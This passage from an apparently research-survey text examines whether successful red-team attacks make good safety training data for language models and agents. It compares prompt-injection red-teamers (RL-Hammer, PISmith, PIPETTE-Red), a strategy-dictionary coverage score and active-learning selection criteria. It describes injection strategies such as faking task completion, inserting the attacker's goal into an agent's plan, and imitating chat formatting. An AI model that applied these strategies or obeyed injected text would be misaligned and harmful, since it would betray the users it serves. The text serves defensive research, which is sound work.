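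This reward comes closer to what a defender needs, but the style score was also the attacker's training target, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Beutel and colleagues did not test whether the more varied attacks produced better defenses.

### Training on near-copies

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained models on the attacks they collected. Their target was Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. One attacker model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, wrote 1,024 almost identical prompts, and 98.45% of them drew a toxic response. When Lee and colleagues tried these prompts on ten other models, the prompts worked 90.81% of the time on Mistral 7B and never on the other nine, which included an updated version of Gemma 2B.

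Lee and colleagues built a more varied attacker using a GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. A prompt with half the reward of the best one should appear half as often instead of disappearing. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the attacker on the prompts that had succeeded during this training. This copy's prompts worked 85.16% of the time on Gemma 2B, less often than the near-identical ones, but also 23% to 77% of the time on each of the ten other models.

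To compare the attacks as training data, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers and had Gemma 2B write a refusal to every prompt. They fine-tuned six copies of Gemma, one on each set, and tested every copy against all six attackers. The copy trained on the varied attacker's prompts was the most robust against the other attackers that had used reinforcement learning. The other five copies, including the one trained on the prompts with the 98.45% success rate, could not withstand the varied attacker. The number of training examples does not explain the difference, since it was the same for every copy.

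Diverse prompts that seldom worked also produced weak defenses. Two of the six attackers imitated existing collections of harmful requests. Their prompts were diverse but worked on Gemma only 3.94% and 18.31% of the time. Another attacker, rewarded for novelty, never found a prompt that worked on Gemma. Copies trained on these three attackers' prompts also remained vulnerable to the varied attacker. Fine-tuning probably had little to correct, since Gemma already responded safely to about 96% of the prompts from the less successful imitator.

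The comparison favors the varied attacker in one respect, because its prompts were also the hardest part of the test and only one of the six copies had trained on prompts from the same source. A fairer test would use attacks from a source unrelated to any of the training sets.

Later work supports the idea that some attackers find weaknesses that others miss. *Active Attacks* (2025) regularly safety-trained the target on the attacks found so far, which pushed the attacker to explore elsewhere. It reports a more than 400-fold gain over earlier methods in cross-attack success rate, which measures how well one method's attacks work on models trained against another's. A gain that large requires a starting rate below 0.25%, so the earlier method's attacks almost always failed on that test.

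### A stronger red-teamer and a weaker defense

He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data for agents, using test attacks that came from neither. The agents ran on two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each red-teamer trained for 250 steps on 560 task pairs, a pair being a user's task and an attacker's task. He and colleagues kept every attack that worked during this training:

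| Model | Red-teamer | Task pairs broken (of 560) | Attacks collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 187 (33.39%) | 4,282 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 385 (68.75%) | 7,132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 141 (25.18%) | 1,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 153 (27.32%) | 1,783 |

The percentages are cumulative attack success rates. PISmith also succeeded much more often per attempt. On Qwen3-4B, about 45% of its 16,000 attempts worked, compared with about 13% of RL-Hammer's 32,000.

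He and colleagues then trained agents on each set of attacks, using reinforcement learning in one case and supervised fine-tuning in the other. They tested every agent on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, and took the worst-case ASR over three attacks. They also ran 97 ordinary tasks without any attack, of which the undefended agents finished 60 with Qwen3-4B and 39 with Llama. In the table, the middle columns give the number of pairs broken, with the worst-case ASR in brackets, and the last two give the number of ordinary tasks finished:

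| Model and training method | Broken (of 40), RL-Hammer's data | Broken (of 40), PISmith's data | Finished (of 97), RL-Hammer's data | Finished (of 97), PISmith's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 48 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 29 | 25 |
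| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 15 | 16 |

PISmith's data produced the weaker defense in three of the four settings. But three of the four differences, including the one that favors PISmith, amount to only one or two task pairs and could easily be due to chance.

The claim that success does not guarantee training value therefore depends mostly on the first row, where the difference is eight pairs. If the two sets of 40 results were independent, a 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both agents faced the same 40 pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison might be more precise, but He and colleagues give only the totals. Retraining the agents from different random seeds could also change the counts. Still, PISmith broke twice as many training pairs on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer did, and its best result there was an advantage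 of one test pair. PISmith should have had a clearer lead if success were a strong guide to training value.

In the last two columns, the Qwen3-4B agent trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's data finished 59 ordinary tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's data finished 53. An agent that gives up more often gives attackers fewer chances, so some of RL-Hammer's advantage may come from lost usefulness rather than better judgment. The Llama agents trained with supervised fine-tuning finished only 15 and 16 tasks, down from 39, which probably explains part of their apparent robustness too.

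The test pairs were also atypical, because He and colleagues chose 40 on which prewritten attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B agent. They did this to save computation, since the two adaptive attacks can each take about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case ASRs are therefore useful for comparing defenses, but they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across the whole benchmark.

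### Counting strategies instead of attacks

He and his colleagues suspected that PISmith had broken more tasks by applying the same few strategies to more of them. To test this, they built a measure of the strategies themselves. Comparing whole texts would not have settled the question, because names, addresses and account numbers make two attacks look different even when they use the same strategy, and a single attack can combine several strategies.

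First, a small language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more records. Each record contains a short name for a strategy, the words in the attack that carry it out, and an explanation of how those words redirect the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector (a list of numbers).

Thousands of these explanations describe the same strategies in different ways. He and colleagues condense them with sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to approximate all the others. If X holds the explanations, D the dictionary and Γ the amount of each dictionary entry that goes into each explanation, the method chooses D and Γ to minimize

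½‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations from the dictionary. The second penalizes using many entries at once, so that each explanation combines only a few. The dictionary has 32 entries, each limited in length because making them larger would otherwise reduce the penalty.

Each entry is still only a list of numbers, so He and colleagues find the original records that best rebuild it and have a language model write a name and description from them. They also merge entries with nearly identical descriptions. One entry in their examples covers attacks that pretend the current task is finished before introducing a new one. Another covers attacks that present the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own work plan.

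The method can then use the dictionary to check whether a new attack contains anything unfamiliar. After the same extraction step, it expresses the attack's explanations as combinations of dictionary entries. A larger language model receives the descriptions of the five most important entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score. An attack that only rewords known strategies should score close to 1, and one with a strategy missing from the dictionary should score close to 0.

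He and colleagues credit the score to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 conference paper on jailbreaks by Dabas, Huynh and colleagues. That paper used a language model to break jailbreak prompts down into recurring strategies. According to He and colleagues, it also found that resistance to new attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number. He's team adapted the method to prompt injection, where a strategy is a way of pulling the agent away from the user's task.

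To test RL-Hammer and PISmith for repetition, He and colleagues sorted each red-teamer's successful attacks by when it had found them. For every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the attacks found up to that point. They measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a set of unseen attacks that imitate the formatting that separates speakers in a chat. If a red-teamer kept discovering strategies that these attacks also use, each new dictionary should explain them better than the last.

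RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two dictionaries, about 50 steps into the 250 training steps. Both red-teamers kept finding successful attacks after that, but the later attacks did little to explain ChatInject.

A falling score is odd, because a collection that only grows can't lose a strategy. He and colleagues suggest that the dictionary mostly fits repeated strategies. With only 32 entries, it may have no separate entry for a rare strategy, even though examples remain in the training set. The score therefore partly reflects how common each strategy is, and may understate how many the red-teamer found.

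The ratings are also coarser than they look. The language model lists the components of the new attack and works out how many the dictionary matches, counting critical components double. A match between 30% and 75% earns a rating of 2, which is rescaled to 0.25. If a match in that range lacks a critical component, the rating drops by a point and the rescaled score becomes 0. RL-Hammer's 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that its dictionary covered a fifth of the strategies in ChatInject. He and colleagues have not checked the ratings against human judgments. A red-teamer could also find many strategies and still score poorly because ChatInject doesn't use them.

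Even if the scores are accurate, they explain only part of the result. Mode collapse in both red-teamers would explain why PISmith's extra successes brought no clear benefit, but not why its data produced a worse defense than RL-Hammer's on Qwen3-4B, unless PISmith's attacks were more repetitive or the repetition itself did harm. He and colleagues say they have not established that low coverage is the only cause.

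### Rewarding new strategies

The same score can serve as a reward. He and colleagues built a third red-teamer, PIPETTE-Red, which earns the usual reward for success plus a coverage reward:

coverage reward = (attack succeeded) × (1 − Explainability Score)

A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns a coverage reward of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker can't earn the reward by writing nonsense that no known strategy explains. Changing capitalization or adding an irrelevant question should not help much either, because the score depends on the explanation of the strategy.

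If the dictionary never changed, PIPETTE-Red could find one strategy outside it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. If it contained only recent attacks, PIPETTE-Red could return to old strategies once they had dropped out. He et al. therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps. They keep the earlier records and add new ones only from attacks that score below 0.5, which also prevents near-copies from crowding out the rest.

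PIPETTE-Red's dictionaries eventually reached scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama when He and colleagues tested them on ChatInject, far above RL-Hammer's. It also broke more training pairs than either of the other red-teamers, 395 of 560 on Qwen3-4B and 230 on Llama. The agents trained on its attacks were the most robust in every setting:

| Model and training method | Broken (of 40), PIPETTE-Red's data | Broken (of 40), better of the other two | Finished (of 97), PIPETTE-Red's data | Finished (of 97), better of the other two |
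|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 8 | 11 | 58 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 5 | 57 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 4 | 10 | 34 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 6 | 29 | 16 |

These agents also finished more ordinary tasks than the others in three settings and one fewer than the best in the fourth. A greater tendency to give up therefore can't explain their robustness.

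PIPETTE-Red had the highest training ASR of the three red-teamers and was also the best source of training data in all four settings. This is evidence against the view that success lowers an attack's training value, but three red-teamers are too few to establish a general relationship.

On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red and PISmith broke almost the same number of training pairs, 395 and 385. Yet after reinforcement learning, attackers broke the agent trained on PIPETTE-Red's data on 8 test pairs and the agent trained on PISmith's data on 19. The earlier rough calculation gives an interval of about 8 to 47 percentage points for this difference, so chance is a less likely explanation here than in the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer. Something other than the success rate must have made PIPETTE-Red's attacks more useful, and better strategy coverage is a plausible explanation.

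There are other possible explanations. PIPETTE-Red supplied 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, about 16% more than PISmith, and 2,112 on Llama, about 18% more. It also covered a wider range of tasks. At each step it made 6 attempts on each of 12 task pairs, while RL-Hammer made 32 attempts on each of 4 pairs and PISmith made 16 on each of 4. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red made 3,000 visits to task pairs and the others made 1,000 each. More visits make it easier to break a pair at least once, which raises the cumulative ASR. They probably also add variety to the training data that is unrelated to strategy.

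He et al. could tell these explanations apart by running PIPETTE-Red without its coverage reward and training on equal numbers of attacks from the same tasks. They don't report this comparison. Their tests of individual components concern PIPETTE-Blue, their method for training the defender.

PIPETTE-Blue has the agent check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. During training, it scores each word the agent writes as well as the outcome. He and colleagues compare how likely each word would be after an instruction to ignore the injection and after an instruction to obey it. Words that are more likely after the first instruction get a higher reward.

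With this method and PIPETTE-Red's data, the agents finished 63 ordinary tasks on Qwen3-4B and 40 on Llama, slightly more than before any safety training. He and colleagues tried the full system on larger models too. On Qwen3.6-27B, one adaptive attack broke the undefended agent on 16 of the 40 pairs and the defended agent on 1, while the other broke them on 28 and 2. These results combine better attacks with a better training method, so they don't show how much the attacks contributed. The attackers were also limited to a 4-billion-parameter model and about 250 attempts per pair, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might break more.

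## Hard examples and informative examples in active learning

Successful attacks can add little to a defense because they are repetitive, or because a model can do badly on an example without being able to learn much from it. An example's hardness is how badly the current model does on it, so an attack's success rate measures its hardness for the target. An example's informativeness is how much learning from it improves the model on the cases that matter. Researchers have studied this difference for decades on tasks such as sorting news stories and recognizing images.

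Much of that research concerns active learning, in which a learning program chooses which examples people should label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that examples are often plentiful, while labeling them is slow and expensive. Marking the individual sounds in a speech recording, for instance, can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. The program therefore trains a model on a few labeled examples, uses the model to pick more from a large unlabeled pool, and trains it again once people have labeled them.

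The simplest way to pick examples to label is uncertainty sampling, which selects those whose labels the model is least sure of. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, tried it on Associated Press headlines. For each of ten categories, such as stories about Burma, a classifier estimated the probability that a headline belonged. The program started with three headlines from the category and then requested four labels in each of 249 rounds, choosing headlines with probabilities close to 50%. Lewis and Gale compared this with relevance sampling, which chose the four headlines most likely to belong, much as a red team prefers the attacks most likely to succeed.

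Each method used 999 labels from a pool of 319,463 headlines. Lewis and Gale scored the classifiers from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the share of a category's headlines a classifier found and the share of its selections that were correct. On the Burma category, uncertainty sampling scored 0.65 and relevance sampling 0.20. Uncertainty sampling had the higher average in all ten categories, although both methods failed on one of them. Lewis and Gale explain that relevance sampling tends to collect redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves.

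Uncertainty sampling selects the unlabeled examples on which the model's predictions are least confident, which are not necessarily the hardest ones. Without labels, the method can't measure how wrong the model is, so it passes over examples on which the model is confident but wrong.

### Uncertainty that more data can remove

A model's uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data should supply. It is aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss, and more data of the same sort won't reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a fuller description of each example can sometimes reduce it. For instance, a classifier may be unable to tell whether a one-line email is spam until it also has the sender's address.

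Uncertainty sampling selects examples the model is unsure about, whether the outcome is random or the model lacks knowledge. It can also collect wrong labels because, as *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes, examples unclear to the classifier are often unclear to the people labeling them.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two by consulting many models that all fit the existing data. Their criterion is called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

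BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

Here x is the example, y its unknown label, D the data so far, and θ the parameters of one plausible model. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label with probability p of "yes", it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term of BALD is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The second is the entropy that remains, on average, within each model. Four cases show how they combine:

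| What the plausible models predict | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within each model | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half say 70%, half say 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half say 99%, half say 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All say 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in the first three rows, so uncertainty sampling would rate those examples equally. If every plausible model predicts 50%, the label gives no information about which model is right. But if half predict 99% and half predict 1%, the label will nearly rule out one of the two groups.

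Houlsby and colleagues derive this formula from the expected drop in uncertainty about θ once the label is known. That drop is hard to calculate for a model with many parameters, and calculating it requires updating the model for every possible label of every candidate. But a label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label, so BALD can use the entropies of labels instead, which are much simpler to calculate. For neural networks, researchers often approximate a set of plausible models by running one network many times with different parts switched off at random.

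BALD can choose redundant examples when a program selects many at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the criterion was meant for picking one example and retraining immediately, but people usually take the several highest-scoring examples together. Ten near-copies of a high-scoring example would all score equally high, even though labeling one would settle most of the uncertainty about the rest.

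More recent work questions how cleanly anyone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which scores designed to measure aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than scores designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of what most researchers expect. A developer who used such scores to look for new kinds of attack might therefore choose the wrong score.

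*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that whether more data can remove a given uncertainty depends on where the data come from. In one case it constructs, unlimited data from the usual source leave the uncertainty unchanged, but a single observation obtained another way removes it. Similarly, if a red-teamer has settled on one strategy, thousands more of its attacks might reveal almost nothing about how the model handles a different strategy, while one example of that other strategy could reveal a lot.

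### Information about the inputs that matter

An example can be informative about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that people need. Suppose a spam filter has no information about whether messages from either of two companies are spam. If all of a company's messages have the same label, then labeling one message from either company is worth 1 bit under BALD. But if all future mail comes from the first company, labeling a message from the second won't improve the filter's predictions on that mail.

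Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore measure information about the labels of target inputs, meaning the inputs on which the model will have to perform. They call this the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of { H[y\* | x\*] − H[y\* | x\*, x, y] }

Here x\* is a randomly drawn target input and y\* is its label. The formula compares the uncertainty about y\* before and after the model learns the label of x. In the spam example, a message from the first company has an EPIG of 1 bit and one from the second has an EPIG of 0. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies EPIG to models that predict from tables of data, notes that the information about a given target is zero exactly when no possible label of x would change the prediction for that target.

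The gap between the two criteria can be extreme. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider a model that has to predict a curve between 0 and 1 and assumes distant points on the curve are almost unrelated. They take measurements at M, 2M, 3M, and so on up to M². As M grows, the total information these measurements give about the curve goes to infinity, while the information they give about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

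They also compared the criteria in experiments. In one, a classifier had to separate two classes of points on a plane, with a pool of 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels. Over 100 repetitions, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges, where test points rarely fell. Accuracy with BALD dropped as the pool grew, since a larger pool contains more of these extreme points. In another experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage over BALD was much larger here than when the task involved every digit.

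Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) resembles the marginal value of an attack, since both measure improvement on chosen test cases. Measuring marginal value means rebuilding the defense with each candidate attack, whereas EPIG estimates the benefit without retraining. But that estimate is unreliable if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a developer can't, in general, get the same benefit by first discarding examples that look unlike the target inputs, because an unusual example can share important features with the targets. The same may be true of attacks. Role-play ranked second in value among the ten categories that Zhou and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, though it could look irrelevant to a developer worried about other jailbreaks.

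Choosing the target inputs is harder for red-teaming than for digits. EPIG still did well in the digit experiments when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the pool, without specifying which digits mattered. That pool contained plenty of 1s and 7s, whereas a pool of known attacks may contain nothing like next year's attacks.

### Groups of questions that models could not learn

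In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied visual question answering, a task on which active learning had given disappointing results. The model receives an image and a question about it, such as "What is on the shelf?" They tested eight active-learning methods, including uncertainty sampling, BALD and a method that selects varied examples, with five models and four datasets. Two datasets were small, with about 4,000 and 5,000 examples and 20 possible answers each. The other two, VQA-2 and GQA, had pools of about 400,000 and 900,000 examples.

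Each run started with 5% to 50% of the pool labeled and added 10% at a time. The active-learning methods generally did no better than random choice, and some did worse. The main exception was one form of uncertainty sampling, which did slightly better with one model on a small dataset.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on the whole pool and recorded how much probability the models gave the correct answer to each question during training. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout, meaning the models never learned to answer them. The active-learning methods selected many of these examples early on and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran low.

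The unlearnable examples fell into groups. In VQA-2, many questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts that it didn't show. In GQA, some questions had several correct answers, and others required more steps of reasoning than the models could manage. Karamcheti and colleagues looked at 100 randomly chosen hard examples, and all belonged to groups like these. Mislabeled examples were rare.

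The models really were uncertain about these questions, so uncertainty sampling kept picking them. The variety-seeking method picked them because they looked different from the existing training data, and it kept picking them because the models never learned to represent them well. Selecting for variety can therefore also favor examples that models learn nothing from, although PIPETTE-Red's coverage reward reduces this risk for attacks by rewarding only those that succeed.

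When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly hard examples, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth gave smaller gains. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully isolate the unlearnable examples. If those made up 25–30% of the pool, removing half must also have removed many learnable ones. The method also can't save labels, because finding the hard examples required labels for the entire pool.

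Most of these questions were unlearnable only for the models in the study. A model that can read text could learn from the questions about signs, so the problem was a mismatch between the example and the learner. Attacks and defenses could be mismatched in the same way. A small classifier that can't decode a cipher can't tell a harmful coded message from a harmless one, so training it on successful cipher attacks might only teach it to block everything in code.

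### Loss that training can reduce

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) turned the distinction between hard and informative examples into a simple rule for data that is already labeled. The constraint there is training time rather than labels. A common response is to train on the examples with the highest loss. A classifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake has a high loss.

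Their rule also requires a second model, trained on a holdout set, which is a sample of data kept apart from the main training set. An example's reducible loss is

reducible loss = (loss under the current model) − (loss under the holdout model)

The loss under the holdout model is called the irreducible loss. It estimates how much of the example's difficulty would remain after the model had learned what similar data can teach. In an invented comparison of three examples, the probabilities in brackets are those that each model gives to the correct label:

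| Example | Loss under current model | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably mislabeled | 4.0 (2%) | 3.8 (2%) | 0.2 |
| Not yet learned | 1.5 (22%) | 0.3 (74%) | 1.2 |
| Already learned | 0.05 (95%) | 0.04 (96%) | 0.01 |

Choosing by loss would put the mislabeled example first, but its reducible loss is a sixth of the second example's, because even a model trained on other data can't predict the mislabeled example's label.

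Mindermann and colleagues derive the rule by asking which example would most improve the model on the holdout set. Answering this directly would mean training on every candidate and testing each time, which they avoid by using Bayes' rule. In the exact version of the theory, learning an example would raise the log-probability of the holdout labels by the same amount as learning the holdout set would raise the log-probability of that example's label. The second amount is the difference between two losses on a single example, and one holdout model is enough to calculate it for the entire training set.

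In practice, the rule relies on several approximations. When Mindermann and colleagues compared its rankings with those of a much more expensive version, the rank correlation was 0.51 with a small holdout model. The rule nevertheless worked well. In the table below, the program repeatedly drew a random batch of examples and trained on the top tenth of it by loss or by reducible loss. The figures are final test accuracies. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 are collections of small labeled images, Clothing-1M contains clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, and the last two are language tasks:

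| Dataset | Highest loss | Random | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomized | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, 10% of labels randomized | 16% | 78% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 72% |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 87% | 90% | 92% |
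| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 78% | 76% | 80% |

Label noise made choosing by loss far worse, but the method also did worse than random choice on four of the six datasets without added noise. Another reason, according to Mindermann and colleagues, is that some hard examples are unlike the inputs the model will receive in use. They tested this with a version of CIFAR-100 in which a fifth of the classes made up 80% of the data. Choosing by loss picked more examples from the rare classes than random choice did, while choosing by reducible loss picked somewhat fewer.

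On Clothing-1M, the rule needed 2 passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random choice reached in 50. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists computation that this count leaves out: training the holdout model, running it once over all the data, and running the current model on every candidate batch. Mindermann and colleagues calculate that the rule still used 2.7 times less computation than random choice on Clothing-1M.

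### Where attacks differ from ordinary data

Label noise should be a smaller problem for red-team data, because the developer usually knows whether the model should refuse or finish the user's task, often even when the attack is partly gibberish. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten characters, and people couldn't label many of them because they showed no recognizable symbol. An optimized suffix may be just as meaningless, but the harmful request before it still determines how the model should respond.

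Some noise remains, since automated judges make mistakes and people disagree about borderline requests. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several messages, uses the model's uncertainty and the judges' disagreement to guide the writing of new attacks. This could find cases near the limit of what a model should do, but it could also collect cases in which the attack's success is a matter of opinion.

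BALD and EPIG average over possible labels, which is unnecessary when the developer knows the correct response. Reducible loss fits this case better because it uses the model's actual loss on that response. As with A-MESS, the developer would need a fresh set of attacks for the final test.

A more serious difference is that attackers choose their inputs. In ordinary data, an example unlike the others is probably also rare in use, so a learner can neglect it with little harm. An attack that is rare today may become common as soon as attackers learn that it works. If the holdout set contains nothing like a new strategy, the holdout model will probably do badly on it too, and the attack's reducible loss will be low. The rule would then reject the attack that PIPETTE-Red's coverage reward favors. Including many strategies in the holdout set would help with known strategies but not with undiscovered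 ones.

### Hardness in safety training

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* directly tests whether harder attacks make better training data. It takes 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and has two Llama models answer each prompt 64 times. A prompt's hardness is the share of its answers that are harmful. The method drops prompts that never worked, about half, because they expose no failure. It also drops those that always worked, 5 on one model and 8 on the other, because the model gave no safe answer to train on.

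The experiment then fine-tunes one copy of each model on the hardest half of the remaining prompts and another copy on a random half, mixed one-to-one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table gives the ASR on new WildJailbreak attacks and the refusal rate on new harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks:

| Model | Training prompts | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
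| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Training on the harder prompts produced lower attack success rates (ASR) on both models. This is good evidence for the ordinary assumption, because every run used the same number of prompts and each prompt kept the same safe answer, though the comparison did not control for variety. The harder prompts also caused more over-refusal, so some of the extra resistance may come from a general reluctance to answer anything that looks like a jailbreak. When the harmless prompts were left out of training, hardness made little difference to the ASR, which was between 0.9% and 3.1% in all four runs.

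The "hardest" half also covers a wide range, since on the 8B model it includes any prompt that worked more than about 9% of the time. In the easier half, 76% of the prompts had worked in at most 3 of 64 attempts. The experiment therefore suggests that attacks that sometimes work are better training data than attacks that almost never do. It doesn't show whether an attack that works 90% of the time is better than one that works 30% of the time.

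Other results suggest that moderate difficulty may be best. *More is Less* (2025) trained six models on seven sets of paired safe and unsafe answers. When the two answers were very easy to tell apart, the models seemed to learn superficial differences in style. Pairs that were moderately easy to tell apart appeared to produce more robust models. But focusing on difficult examples can backfire. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a model that screens prompts classify each training example four times, and counted an example as difficult if the model got it right two or three times. Further reinforcement learning on these examples improved detection of harmful content on some tasks but lowered the overall score.

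A small, well-chosen set of examples may be enough. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples from WildJailbreak made models about as safe as all 40,000 did. Selecting with keyword rules took 21,566 examples to reach similar results, and selecting with a language model as judge took 5,616. The comparison did not include 700 examples chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from good selection and how much from redundancy in the full set.

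*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages safety, selected 100 harmless examples whose effect on a model's weights resembled that of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate to more than 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Reading the selected examples would not have revealed this effect, because they contained nothing harmful. The experiment concerns damage rather than defense, but it suggests that developers may need to measure how training on an attack changes a model, because the attack's content and success rate may not show this.

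## How difficulty affects what a model can learn next

An example that a model can't learn from now may be useful later in training, so the order of the examples could matter as well as which ones are chosen. Machine learning has two opposite approaches to this. In curriculum learning, the model trains on easy examples first and harder ones later. Self-paced learning does the same but counts an example as easy when its loss under the current model is low, so which examples count as easy changes as the model improves. Hard-example mining instead concentrates on the examples the current model gets most wrong. A developer who trains on the attacks with the highest success rates is doing a kind of hard-example mining.

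### Easy first or hard first

*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compares more than 25,000 models trained on four image datasets in various orders and at various paces. Ordering images by difficulty didn't help in standard training, but starting with easy images did help when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

Support for hard examples comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They trained a language model several times over the same data and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer on each pass. Examples with a steadily high probability are easy to learn, and those with a steadily low one are hard to learn. If the probability fluctuates, the example is ambiguous for that model. One of their datasets was WinoGrande, where the model uses common sense to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two options. They trained new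 models on a third of the data, chosen in different ways, and also tested them on WSC, an older set of similar questions:

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The ambiguous third did best of the four selections and beat the full dataset on WSC, by only 1.6 points. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept just the most ambiguous 17% of the data, the model did no better than guessing, although random subsets of that size still worked. When they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones, the model outperformed one trained on a random subset.

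Hard-to-learn examples also include many errors. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a model's low confidence to flag examples that might have wrong labels. In the samples they checked by hand, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or unclear, compared with 4% of the rest.

### How much data there is

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, offer a reason why both traditions can be right. They analyzed a simple classifier that learns a straight boundary between two classes, where examples closer to the boundary are harder. When there were few examples per parameter, keeping only the easiest examples worked better than choosing at random, and keeping only the hardest worked worse. When there were plenty of examples per parameter, keeping the hardest worked best.

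A model learns roughly where the boundary lies from easy examples and refines its exact position with hard ones. If it has little data, it hasn't learned the rough position yet, so hard examples are of little use. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when training an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10.

Their theory also predicts that a developer should keep a smaller and harder share of the examples as the pool grows. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes this, arguing that selecting by a difficulty score generally works poorly when it keeps about 30% of the data or less.

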